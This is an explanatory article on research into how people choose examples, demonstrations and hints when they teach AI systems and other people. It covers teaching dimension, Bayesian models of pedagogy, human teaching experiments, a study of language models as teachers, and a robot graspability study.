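# Do people naturally teach AI systems in ways that help the learner?

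## What it means to teach in a way that helps the learner

People teach AI systems by supplying material to learn from, such as labelled pictures, demonstrations of a task, praise and blame, written instructions, and judgments about which of two answers is better. Someone chooses each item, and a learner can learn far more from some choices than from others. Psychologists, roboticists and computer scientists have tested how well people choose without instruction, and have compared their choices with the ones that would have helped the learner most. In this research, the teacher is the person who supplies the material, and the learner is the person or program that learns from it.

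A teacher can give a learner several kinds of input. To give an example, the teacher labels an item, as when a parent points out a spaniel and a fox and calls only the spaniel a dog. A demonstration is a performance of the task itself, such as loading a dishwasher while a new flatmate watches. Rewards and punishments are reactions to what the learner has just done, such as a biscuit for the puppy that sits or a sharp "no" for the one that chews the chair. The teacher can also state a rule in words ("the good knives never go in the dishwasher"). A comparison picks the better of two attempts, as when an optician's customer picks the sharper of two lenses. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also lists the correction, in which a person improves an imperfect attempt.

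Some forms of feedback can convey more than others. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every form as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration is a choice from every course of action the person could have taken, so the one they took counts as better than all the rest. In their example, a robot must get past a rug to reach a goal. Comparing two routes that both end at the goal can convey that the rug is off limits but conveys nothing about the goal, whereas a demonstration conveys both. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describe pairwise comparison, the common input for fine-tuning language models, as a very limited way to give feedback. But a demonstration can still fail to show which goal the person has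 in mind, if they take a route that would make equal sense under several goals.

### Informative for whom?

An example is informative if it rules out many of the wrong answers that a particular learner still considers possible. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows with a small case that how informative an example is depends heavily on the learner.

A teacher wants a program to learn the slope of a straight line through the origin, and the true slope is 1. If the program uses ordinary least squares, the standard method of minimizing squared errors, one point on the line is enough, say (1, 1). Another common method, ridge regression, adds a penalty that pulls the slope towards zero. With penalty weight λ and a single point (x, y), it gives a slope of xy / (x² + λ). If λ = 1, the point (1, 1) gives a slope of one half. To get the right slope from a point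 at x = 1, the teacher has to show (1, 2), which is not on the line. The same point would give a slope of 2 with least squares, and two thirds with ridge regression if λ = 2.

A teacher who refuses to show false points can come close by choosing a true point further out, since (10, 10) gives 100/101. But only a teacher who knew about the penalty would have a reason to do this.

Whether teaching is good therefore depends on the learner. Zhu and colleagues point out that a single set of examples cannot in general teach a whole class perfectly, even if the teacher knows exactly how each student learns, so the teacher must decide whether to serve the worst-off student or the average one. This complicates experiments that score people's teaching, because the score depends on which learner the experimenters chose. A person with a low score may have taught in a way that would suit a different learner.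 For example, someone who treats a program like a small child may be giving lessons that would work very well for a child.

### Version space and teaching dimension

Suppose 1,023 points lie in a row. Every point to the left of some threshold is negative, every point to the right is positive, and the learner has to find the threshold. It may lie before the first point, after the last, or in one of the 1,022 gaps between neighbours, so there are 1,024 hypotheses about where it is. The version space is the set of hypotheses that still fit everything the learner has seen. At the start it contains all 1,024.

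Each labelled point narrows down the 1,024 possible thresholds. A learner that chooses its own questions does best to ask about the middle point first, because either answer leaves 512 thresholds. Each further question can halve that number, so the learner finds the threshold after 10 labels. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only 2 examples, the last negative point and the first positive one, which together eliminate the other 1,023 thresholds. If points instead arrive at random, with repeats, the learner needs about 1,535 draws on average to see both of those points.

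Zhu and colleagues give the corresponding figures for a continuous line. Placing the threshold to within a thousandth takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, around 10 questions, or 2 examples chosen by a teacher. Greater precision requires more random examples or more questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of count into a general measure, the teaching dimension. For each concept in a class, take the shortest list of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other. The teaching dimension is the length of the list for the concept that needs the longest one:

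TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest list that singles out c)

The teaching dimension for the row of points is 2, although a threshold at either end needs only one example. Because the hardest concept sets the teaching dimension, a single concept can raise it for the whole class. Suppose at most one of 100 lamps is broken. A teacher can teach "lamp 37 is broken" by showing lamp 37. To teach "all the lamps work", the teacher has to show all 100, because any lamp left out might be the broken one. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, but it falls to 1 if the learner knows beforehand that one lamp is broken. Goldman and Kearns used a class of this shape to prove that removing one concept can greatly reduce the teaching dimension.

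Goldman and Kearns also require that the examples work for any learner whose answer fits the data. This prevents a kind of cheating in which teacher and learner agree in advance that the fifth item on the list stands for the fifth concept, whatever the item's label. Every concept would then need just one example.

The measure assumes a learner that never makes a mistake when checking a hypothesis against an example. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) drops this assumption. The teacher must then choose examples that make the learner likely to guess correctly, given its errors. If those errors have a probability below one half and do not depend on the concept, extra examples cannot lower a suitably cautious learner's chance of success. Repetition that looks wasteful on a strict count may then be useful. Where items differ on many features, it can also help to start with clear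 cases and move towards the boundary later, as Zhu (2012) argued in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*. A person may therefore have good reasons to give five examples, even though an ideal teacher needs only two for an ideal learner.

### The Bayesian model of teaching

Teaching dimension separates hypotheses that fit the examples from those that don't. But often several hypotheses fit, and some are more plausible than others. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Both are true examples of even numbers, and they are equally likely in a random draw with replacement from a finite list. Yet a beginner who sees 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2.

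Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, captured the difference in a formula for the teacher's choice:

P(example | concept) ∝ P(concept | example)^α

The left side of the equation is the probability that the teacher shows an example when teaching a concept. The right side is the strength of the learner's belief in that concept after seeing the example, raised to the power α. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and α expresses how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept. At α = 1, the teacher picks each example in proportion to the belief it produces. As α grows without limit, the teacher picks only the best examples. Shafto and colleagues fixed α at 1 for all their results. They let the teacher sometimes pick weaker examples because always picking the best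 one depends on knowing the learner's assumptions exactly.

A simple example uses the whole numbers from 2 to 10 and two concepts, "even" (2, 4, 6, 8, 10) and "power of two" (2, 4, 8), which the learner thinks are equally likely beforehand.

A literal teacher does the task or answers the question without considering what a learner will infer. A literal learner assumes its data comes from such a teacher. Suppose the concept being taught is either "even" (2, 4, 6, 8, 10) or "power of two" (2, 4, 8), and the learner starts out considering both equally likely. A literal teacher picks a number at random from the concept, so 4 has probability 1/5 under "even" and 1/3 under "power of two". By Bayes' rule, a learner who sees a 4 gives "power of two" a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5) = 0.625. A 2 or an 8 gives the same result, while a 6 or a 10 rules out "power of two".

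A pedagogical teacher chooses examples based on what the learner will infer from them. Suppose the teacher wants to convey "even" to the literal learner. Each number's weight is the learner's belief in "even" after seeing it, which is 0.375 for 2, 4 and 8, and 1 for 6 and 10. The weights add up to 3.125, so with α = 1 the teacher shows 6 or 10 with probability 0.32 each, and 2, 4 or 8 with probability 0.12 each. A random choice would give each number a probability of 0.20. For "power of two", the numbers 2, 4 and 8 are equally helpful, so the teacher shows each with probability 1/3, the same as in a random choice.

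A pragmatic learner assumes that a pedagogical teacher chose its data. When it sees a 4, it reasons that someone teaching "even" would more likely have shown a 6 or a 10, so it gives "power of two" a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.12), or about 0.735. It infers more from the same number because it counts the lack of a better example as evidence. This extra confidence is misplaced if the person meant "even" and said 4 because it was the first number to come to mind.

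How much the pragmatic learner gains depends on how selective it takes the teacher to be:

| α | Teacher of "even" shows 6 or 10 (each) | Teacher of "even" shows 2, 4 or 8 (each) | Pragmatic learner that sees 4: probability of "power of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.735 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

This reasoning could continue, with a teacher who allows for the pragmatic learner, a learner who allows for that teacher, and so on. With α = 1, the probabilities in this example converge. The teacher of "even" then shows 6 or 10 with probability 0.40 each, and the learner that sees a 4 gives "power of two" a probability of 5/6. Shafto and colleagues define ideal pedagogical reasoning by such a stable point, but stress that people may reach it without thinking through these steps. Other researchers use fewer steps. *Pedagogical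 learning* (2017) uses a literal learner, a teacher who helps that learner, and a second learner that expects that teacher. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) first trains a student program on random examples of the concept, then fits the teacher to that student.

### Rewards, policies and goals

When a learner has to act, the teacher often needs to convey a goal. Researchers express goals as rewards, which are numbers for how good a situation or an action is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a robot that puts away the dishes, the reward might be 10 points for a glass on its shelf and minus 50 for a broken one, and the policy might include slowing down when the cat is nearby.

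The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the learner would otherwise do in that situation. If the robot's present habits earn 5 points on average from the kitchen doorway, and going round the table earns 8, going round the table has an advantage of 3. Once the robot always goes round the table, the advantage is zero, even though the route still earns 8. A person who praises or blames the robot may be reacting to the improvement or to the action itself. Jeon and colleagues model praise as a sign that the robot did at least as well as the person expected. Under that model, two people who agree about the goal can react differently to the same action if one expected more.

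Inverse reinforcement learning is the practice of inferring the goal or reward that explains observed behaviour. People do it all the time. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, shoes in a neat row by the front door tell a newcomer something about what the household wants, because shoes do not line themselves up. Programs of this kind usually assume that people act well but imperfectly, so that

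P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β × reward of that behaviour)

Here exp is the exponential function, and β expresses how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high β the person almost always picks the best option. The formula doesn't include a learner, so it describes a literal teacher, someone who does the task without tailoring it to what an observer might infer.

Ho and colleagues account for the learner by combining this with the Bayesian model of teaching. Their demonstrator chooses behaviour in proportion to P(reward | behaviour)^α, where P(reward | behaviour) is the probability an observer would assign to that reward after seeing the behaviour. In their example, a cook who only wants a chicken dinner works as efficiently as hygiene allows, while a cook with a complete novice watching might make sure the novice sees them wash their hands thoroughly after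 handling the raw meat, because this shows that the meat is a hazard.

### Why human input may tell the learner little

A person's input may be uninformative because they are not trying to teach, misjudge the learner, or find good teaching too much effort. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

Much human behaviour that a program could learn from has some other purpose. Jeon and colleagues describe people as leaking information through such behaviour. For example, someone who shoves a robot aside or switches it off in a panic reveals a preference, but mainly wants the robot to stop. This behaviour can be informative, but people don't choose it to teach the learner what it doesn't yet know. If this is why the input is poor, asking people to teach should change what they do.

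Other people do try to teach, but they choose examples for a learner unlike the one they have. In the number example, the teacher of "even" could rely on 6 because it excluded the only rival concept. If the learner also considers "multiple of three" (3, 6, 9) possible, seeing a 6 leads a literal learner to favour that concept and give "even" a probability of only 0.375. A teacher who hasn't thought of multiples of three will keep showing 6.

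Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) found something similar in *When teaching breaks down*. They told 20 people that a machine lit up when two particular blocks were on it together, and asked them to produce examples for someone who knew nothing about the machine. On average, the teachers rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7, but only half of the 200 people who then saw the examples could predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake. The researchers also tested the examples on a computer model of a rational learner. With 30 simple rules to choose from, the model identified the right one from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. With 120 rules, it succeeded with only 5. Some of the human learners went beyond even these rules, and thought that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word. Most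 of the teachers' examples would therefore have worked for a learner who considered fewer possibilities. Aboody and colleagues connect this with the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty people have in imagining a mind that lacks what they know.

Knowing about the learner should help people teach it. Teaching guidance, or instructions on how to choose informative input for a given learner, can provide some of this knowledge, and so can the learner itself. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had 30 people teach a card-sorting rule to a program, which estimated what each teacher thought it knew. When that belief seemed wrong, the program told the teacher which part of the rule it was still unsure of. This feedback led people to place more informative cards.

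Working out what a learner is missing also takes effort, and there are easier ways to pick an example. Harootonian and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, found that some people reasoned about the learner's knowledge while others used rules of thumb. In the task, as described in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), the teacher sees the path a learner took through a network of points worth different rewards, and may reveal one connection. A careful teacher works out from the path which connections the learner probably does not know. A quicker method is to reveal a connection between two valuable points, whether or not the learner needs it. When the experimenters had people mark three connections the learner might not know before choosing one to teach, their teaching improved,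 and it stayed better after the marking stopped. The exercise gave people no new facts about the learner, so at least some of them apparently could have reasoned this way from the start but had not made the effort.

A single poor example seldom shows why the teacher chose it. Someone who offers 4 to teach "even" may have simply named an even number, forgotten that 4 is also a power of two, or not cared to look for a better example. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to vary the instructions, what the teacher knows about the learner, or the effort required, and see whether people choose differently.

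## Teaching other people with examples and hints

People have practised teaching each other since childhood, so if they teach well at all, they should do so when teaching another person. Experiments in which one person picks examples or hints for another therefore give a baseline for judging how people teach machines.

### Examples that rule out the alternatives

Shafto and colleagues tested their formula for the teacher's choice with a game. Eighteen students at the University of Louisville saw rectangles on a square board and clicked on points to help an imagined learner work out where each rectangle was. A click inside the rectangle left a green circle, and a click outside left a red cross. For 30 of the rectangles, the students could mark two points.

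To be certain where a rectangle is, a learner needs six points: two inside it at opposite corners, and one just outside each of its four sides. A teacher who can click only two points has to rely on the learner to infer the exact boundaries.

Shafto and colleagues use a smaller version of the problem to show which points are best. Suppose the board is a row of three squares, and the hidden shape is a run of one, two or three neighbouring squares, which gives six possible runs. The teacher wants to convey the full run of three by marking two squares. If the teacher marks both ends, only the full run fits. If the teacher marks the middle and one end, a run of two also fits, so a literal learner gives the full run a probability of only one half. A teacher who picks each pair in proportion to the learner's resulting belief in the full run (α = 1) will mark the two ends half the time and each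 of the other pairs a quarter of the time, whereas a teacher who marks at random would pick each pair a third of the time.

On the full board, the same reasoning implies that two points inside the rectangle should go in opposite corners, and points outside it should go close to its edge. The students mostly clicked there. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, compared with 50% for random clicking. Of the outside points, 97% were in the zone nearest the rectangle, compared with a third for random clicking.

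Two points at opposite corners of a rectangle also fit every larger rectangle that contains them. A learner has reason to choose the smallest rectangle only if they assume the teacher would have clicked further out for a larger one. Another 26 students, who believed a teacher had picked the points, made this assumption and drew rectangles with the two points in the corners. A further 29 students, who picked their own points and then found out which ones were inside, showed no such preference for corners.

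Students missed some hints, however. When one point was inside and the other outside, students who believed a teacher had chosen the points, but who hadn't taught, did not treat the inside point as a corner. The 18 who had just been teachers tended to, though the evidence for this is weak. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they used, so they don't have to work out the teacher's reasoning from scratch.

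The experimenters generated the points these learners saw, so the game shows that teachers and learners had compatible expectations, but it does not measure how much anyone learned from a real teacher.

People also chose informative examples for concepts without a sharp boundary. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 Berkeley students a set of 27 cards, each showing a line, and asked them to pick three that would teach someone what lengths to expect. The lines ranged from 8 to 22 millimetres, and most were near the average of 14.5. Nearly half the students chose one of the six shortest lines, one of the six longest and one from the middle fifteen, which conveys both the typical length and the spread. Three cards drawn at random would give this mix about 18% of the time.

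Another 84 people saw three cards and judged which new lines belonged to the same category. Some saw cards chosen by a teacher and others saw random cards, but the experimenters misled half of each group about how the cards were chosen. People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths. Those who believed this but had actually seen random cards accepted the narrowest range. Random cards tend to span less of the category's range, and these learners took the narrower span as deliberate.

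In a third experiment, 30 students taught how three variables affected one another by choosing two demonstrations, each of which switched one variable on. If two causes share an effect, the best choice is to switch on each cause in turn. If one cause has two effects, no pair of demonstrations can fully distinguish this structure from a chain, in which the first variable triggers the second and the second triggers the third, because switching on the first variable in a chain also activates everything. The model predicts that the teacher will most often switch on the same cause twice, since someone teaching a chain would have used one of the demonstrations on the middle variable. Across the six possible pairs of demonstrations, the students' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher for all three structures.

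Even young children choose examples with some care. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment from 2010 in which Rhodes, Gelman and Brickman asked six-year-olds to teach a fact about dogs. The children could show either three dalmatians or a mix of a golden retriever, a dalmatian and a collie. They were more likely to choose the mix, which makes it clear that the fact is not just about dalmatians.

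### Examples that suit human learners

In the rectangle game, a point just outside the edge is very informative because the learner can see exactly where it lies. Examples near a boundary are less informative when they are hard to tell apart. In experiments that Avrahami and colleagues published in 1997, people taught categories of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. A category might consist of the small semicircles, or the small ones with a narrow angle. The teachers preferred examples well inside the category.

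These were poor choices if judged only by how many hypotheses they eliminated. But Shafto and colleagues found that their model made broadly similar choices when its learner had imperfect eyesight, because such a learner can easily mistake a borderline example for one on the other side of the boundary. People who show clear cases may therefore be allowing for a learner who cannot measure precisely. This habit would be much less useful for teaching a program that measures precisely.

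In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's examples help other people learn. They asked 151 people to play master artisans teaching an apprentice to make necklaces of ten beads in two colours. Each of 18 villages had three favourite motifs, patterns of two or three beads, and a necklace would sell there only if it contained all three. For each village, the teacher made one sample necklace, from which the apprentice had to work out the motifs. Teachers could earn a bonus of up to a dollar if learners did well with their sample necklaces.

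Suppose the two colours are 0 and 1, and a village likes 000, 11 and 001. Either of these necklaces would sell:

- 0000000111, which breaks down into 000, 00, 001 and 11
- 0001100011, which breaks down into 0, 001, 1, 000 and 11

The learner sees only the unbroken string. Besides the three correct motifs, the first necklace contains four other patterns of two or three beads, and the second contains six. Ham and colleagues counted 13 wrong sets of motifs that could explain the first necklace and 46 that could explain the second. Long runs of one colour repeat the same few patterns, so the learner has fewer wrong answers to consider. A simple necklace can therefore be more informative than a varied one.

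The teachers' necklaces were much simpler than necklaces picked at random from the valid ones would be. The Bayesian model of teaching also favoured simple necklaces, although it had no built-in bias towards them. A rival model that had this bias but didn't account for the learner fitted people's choices less well.

People made even simpler necklaces than the model did. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, while the model favored 1000000101. From left to right, the first necklace contains 00, then 100, then 101, with no extra beads between them. In the second, 100 comes first, but four more 0s separate it from 101. The model described the teachers' choices best after Ham and colleagues added a preference for motifs that follow one another from the left. The teachers apparently expected learners to read necklaces from left to right.

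Ham and colleagues then showed each of 295 learners six necklaces made by human teachers, six made by the Bayesian model and six that a program had picked at random from the valid ones. The learners didn't know which were which. They had to name the three motifs and make two new necklaces. They named the most motifs after seeing a human teacher's necklace, fewer after the model's and the fewest after a random one. The necklaces they made were also closest to correct after a human teacher's example, but they were not clearly closer after the model's examples than after random ones.

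So the model's choices were ideal only for the learner it assumed, one that considers every way to divide up a necklace equally plausible. Real people seem to start at the left. If Ham and colleagues had scored the teachers only by how closely they matched the model, they would have marked people down for choices that helped. The result is also a reason for caution about machine learners, because a layout that helps a learner who reads from left to right would not help a program that treats every position alike.

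Learning from a single necklace was still hard. On average, people named about one of the three motifs, compared with 1.17 for a computer learner that assumed random examples. In 30% of trials, they named motifs that didn't fit the necklace, which may reflect inattention. The task also helped the teachers, because the program accepted only necklaces that contained all three motifs.

### Possibilities the teacher overlooks

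The teachers in these games knew what kinds of answers the learner would consider. The hidden shape had to be a rectangle, and a motif had to have two or three beads. Outside such games, a teacher has to guess which wrong answers a learner might find plausible.

The teachers in the experiment with the light-up machine overlooked some of the explanations a learner might consider. In the 2023 journal version of this work, *When naïve pedagogy breaks down*, Aboody and colleagues concluded that adults choose examples rationally but misjudge what the learner believes.

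The results of the rectangle game and the machine experiment are therefore compatible. People can pick examples that separate a given set of possibilities, but they can overlook other possibilities that matter to the learner. Choosing more carefully among the possibilities they have already thought of won't fix this. The teachers in Aboody's experiment also had little reason to suspect they had missed any, because they felt sure that learners would understand.

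A learner who can reply may reveal a misunderstanding. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024), teachers chose examples with the learner's background knowledge in mind and changed them in response to feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples did not match what they already knew. In most of the other experiments, teachers got no replies, which leaves out a large part of how people normally correct each other's misunderstandings.

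### Working out what a learner lacks

Teachers can also infer what a person knows from what that person does. A driving instructor who watches a pupil take a long detour can guess that the pupil doesn't know the short cut. Psychologists call such reasoning about another person's knowledge and beliefs mentalizing.

Brain scans provide evidence that people keep track of what learners believe when they teach. Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, scanned 28 people while they chose examples to teach others to answer abstract multiple-choice questions. The teachers tracked learners' beliefs using brain regions associated with mentalizing.

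*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* measured how often people make this effort. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the paper in July 2026, according to the Niv Lab (2026) at Princeton. The study used the task in which a teacher sees a learner's path through a map of linked circles and may reveal one link. The learner starts at the top, moves down one level at a time, and collects the points each circle is worth. The teacher sees the whole map, while the learner knows only some of the links and takes the best path it can find with those. The learner is a simple program, but the teachers don't know this.

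In an example from the instructions, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The middle circle on this path also has a link to a circle worth 3. A learner who knew about that link would have taken it, so the teacher can infer that the learner doesn't know about it. If the teacher reveals it, the learner will collect 2 + 1 + 3 = 6.

A teacher using the rule of thumb adds up the points at the two ends of each link and picks the link with the highest sum, without any of this reasoning. Here the link with the highest sum, 1 + 3 = 4, is the same one the careful teacher chooses.

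The rule fails with different numbers. Suppose the learner collects 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 6, and the circle worth 2 has an unused link to one worth 3. Revealing that link would raise the total to 8. Elsewhere on the map, a link joins a circle worth 4 to one worth 2, but it can be reached only through circles worth nothing, so a path through it earns 6 at most. A teacher following the rule would compare 4 + 2 = 6 with 2 + 3 = 5 and reveal the first link, which gains the learner nothing.

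The ideal teacher in the study, which Harootonian and colleagues call the Bayes-optimal teacher, considers every set of links that the learner might know:

expected gain from a link = sum over possible sets of links of P(set | path) × (best total with the new link − best total without it)

Here P(set | path) is the probability that the learner knows exactly that set of links, given the path they took. The calculation matters most when a better route depends on two links. Suppose such a route would add 4 points, but the learner didn't take it. The learner must then lack at least one of the links. If each link was equally likely to be known or unknown beforehand, three cases are equally likely: the learner lacks only the first link, only the second, or both. Revealing the first link helps only in the first case, so its expected gain is 4/3, or about 1.3 points. A link that would add only 2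 points, but which the learner certainly doesn't know, is a better hint.

Harootonian and colleagues scored each hint by its expected gain as a share of the best possible gain on that map. People's average scores fell into two clusters. Higher-scoring people chose hints that fitted the model in which the teacher infers what the learner lacks, while many lower-scoring people chose hints that fitted the rule of thumb. An average across everyone would therefore describe few people well. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) also found in an earlier report on the task, *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, that the most effective teachers inferred what the learner knew, though teachers as a group mixed this with general rules.

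The same person may use either method, depending on the circumstances. In another experiment, people taught on 15 training maps and then on five test maps where the rule of thumb worked badly. The rule had worked well on all the training maps for some people and badly for others. The first group relied on it more afterwards and did worse on the test.

Nobody told these teachers how their hints had turned out, so they can't have learned from success or failure. Perhaps people stop reasoning carefully when they find that it keeps leading to the obvious link. That would be a sensible way to save effort while the maps stay the same, but it would leave teachers unprepared when the maps change.

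Having people first mark three links that the learner might not know counteracted this effect. The benefit lasted into the test maps, where people did no marking, and it didn't depend on whether the rule had worked on their training maps. Harootonian and colleagues also tried a second exercise, in which people marked three links attached to the most valuable circles. This pushed people towards the rule of thumb and could make them teach worse when the rule was misleading. Both exercises made people stop and mark three links before they taught, so a pause alone can't explain the first exercise's benefit, and what people thought about while marking must also have mattered.

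It is less clear how much of the benefit came from prompting people to use a skill they already had. The instructions for the exercise, at least in the version for language models, explain that you can tell a link is missing because the learner would have taken it if they had known about it. People who read a similar explanation may have learned how to find missing links as well as the habit of looking for them.

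The scores also depend on the learner always taking the best path it knows, as the program does. If the program misses a better path, the teacher can reliably infer that it lacks some knowledge. A real pupil might know the better path but overlook it, or add up the points wrongly. The careful teacher's inference would then be less certain, and the rule of thumb might be at less of a disadvantage.

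### Language models as teachers

In April 2026, Harootonian and colleagues reported how a dozen language models taught in the same task. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since come out. The models read the map as a list of links and point values, saw the learner's path, and named one link to reveal. Most models did the task about 30 to 40 times, starting fresh each time, with 40 maps per run. Like the human teachers, they received no feedback.

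Most of the models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, in the same range as the better human teachers. Their choices also matched that teacher's more closely than they matched the rule of thumb. A few models were less consistent. GPT-4o was closest to people in both its average score and its spread, and repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fitted a mixture of strategies. Maps that were hard for people were usually hard for the models too. Across the 20 maps, seven models' scores correlated with people's at between about 0.76 and 0.89, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation.

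Harootonian and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people use rules of thumb to save effort, which a language model may not need to do. If this explanation is right, limiting how much text a model can produce before it answers should push it towards simpler rules, which they propose testing in future work.

The marking exercise gave a different result with models than with people. When asked for three links the learner might not know, the models tended to pick likely ones, and when asked for links between valuable circles, they picked those. But marking the gaps in the learner's knowledge did not reliably improve the models' hints on the later test maps. Several models taught worse after one of the exercises, most noticeably after marking the valuable circles. Some models' hints were already worse during training, right after the marking.

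This may be partly because models that already teach almost perfectly have little room to improve, but that can't explain why some got worse. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that a model may do the marking as a separate task and not use the result when it chooses a hint. A tutoring program that first lists what a pupil doesn't know may therefore produce a sensible list and still choose the wrong thing to teach.

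The models could match the Bayes-optimal teacher this closely without reasoning about what the learner knows. They may have learned a more elaborate shortcut that turns paths and point values into good hints. On most maps, this shortcut would give the same hints as reasoning about the learner's knowledge, so Harootonian and colleagues propose testing models on maps designed to make shortcuts fail, and with learners who choose their paths in unfamiliar ways.

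## Teaching a robot which objects can be grasped

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The task closely resembles the row of points with a hidden threshold, where an ideal learner needs only two examples, so the researchers could compare people's choices with a known best answer.

Each participant first arranged photographs of 31 common objects, including food, furniture and animals, along a ruler by how easy they were to grasp. The researchers had already fixed a building at one end and a toothbrush at the other. The participant then wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each photograph. This gave every object a position between 0 and 1 and every participant their own boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects, so it did not matter if people disagreed about a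 particular animal.

To teach, the participant held one of the 29 loose cards up to the robot and said whether the object was graspable. Sixteen people could describe the object in their own words, while the other 15 could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". All of them were told to use as few cards as they felt necessary.

The robot only followed movement in the room with its gaze. It did not learn from the teaching or respond to it, but the participants did not know this. Differences between teachers therefore could not come from differences in how the robot reacted. However, the teachers also could not tell whether the robot had understood, which may have led them to add cards just in case. The researchers could not measure whether any of the lessons would have worked.

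### Borderline cases or clear ones

Two ideas about good teaching lead to opposite strategies here. Based on the teaching dimension, the teacher should show only the two cards on either side of the boundary. In curriculum learning, a method of training programs on easy examples before hard ones, the teacher would start with the most and least graspable objects and work inwards. That is a slow start for a learner looking only for a threshold, because the boundary could be almost anywhere between a toothbrush, which is graspable, and a building, which is not.

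None of the 31 participants started at or near their boundary. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object. They used about eight cards on average, and the longest lesson had 15. When the researchers asked why they had not started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

Khan and colleagues sorted the lessons into three strategies. A lesson was "positive-only" if every card showed a graspable object. Otherwise, it was "extreme" if the first two cards had different labels and "linear" if they had the same label, with "linear" meaning a sweep along the row from one end to the other. They moved two people to the extreme group by hand. The final counts were 14 extreme lessons, 14 linear and three positive-only.

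The rule is rough, since it mostly depends on the second card. When Zhu presented the same data at a workshop in 2012, three people had changed groups, so 15 lessons were classed as extreme and 13 as linear. The first cards also do little to distinguish these strategies, because a linear sweep starts at one end too. The finding that nobody began near the boundary is solid, but only about half the participants followed the order that curriculum learning recommends.

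All three positive-only teachers were in the group that could speak freely. They explained to the robot why their objects were graspable, and Khan and colleagues suggest that they may have felt they had already described the rule and needed no counterexamples. The researchers report a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.04), but it rests on only three people. If freedom to speak made no difference, all three would still fall in that group about one time in eight.

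### Why extreme examples can help

Khan and colleagues argue that starting with extremes makes sense if the learner does not know which feature matters. A squirrel in a photograph is graspable, but it is also brown and furry. Zhu's slides list about fifty features that people associate with squirrels, including "is afraid of people" and "is found in Belgium". A learner that has seen only a few cards could mistake any of these features for the meaning of "graspable".

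Suppose the learner considers two features, graspability and the brightness of the photograph, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher shows two borderline objects with graspability 0.51 and 0.49, whose photographs happen to have brightness 0.8 and 0.3. The learner can explain the labels with a graspability threshold between 0.49 and 0.51, a range of 0.02, or with a brightness threshold between 0.3 and 0.8, a range of 0.5. If it picks at random from all these thresholds, it will choose a brightness threshold 96% of the time, and its judgments of new objects will be no better than chance.

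If the teacher instead shows objects with graspability 1 and 0, and their brightness values are the same as before, the range for graspability is 1. The learner picks the right feature two thirds of the time. It may put the threshold in the wrong place, but its expected error falls from 48% to 33%.

The general version has d features, of which only one matters, and the true boundary is at ½ on that feature. The learner follows one feature at a time. It picks a rule at random from those that fit the examples, and keeps it until an example contradicts it. The teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b on the relevant feature. The learner's expected error is then

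error = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

Here c is the distance between the two examples on each irrelevant feature, added up over all of them. It measures how much of the version space consists of rules about the wrong features. Khan and colleagues proved that the error is lowest when

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2 and b = 1 − a

If the teacher ignores the irrelevant features, the two examples will differ by an average of a third on each one, so the average value of c is (d − 1)/3. With ten features, c is 3 and a is (√15 − 3 + 1)/2, or about 0.94, which puts the best negative example at about 0.06. With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and both examples belong at the boundary, 0.5.

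The table shows the best position for the positive example and the learner's expected error after one pair of examples, with c at its average value.

| Features | c | Best a | Error with a borderline pair | Error with the best pair | Error with the most extreme pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.94 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
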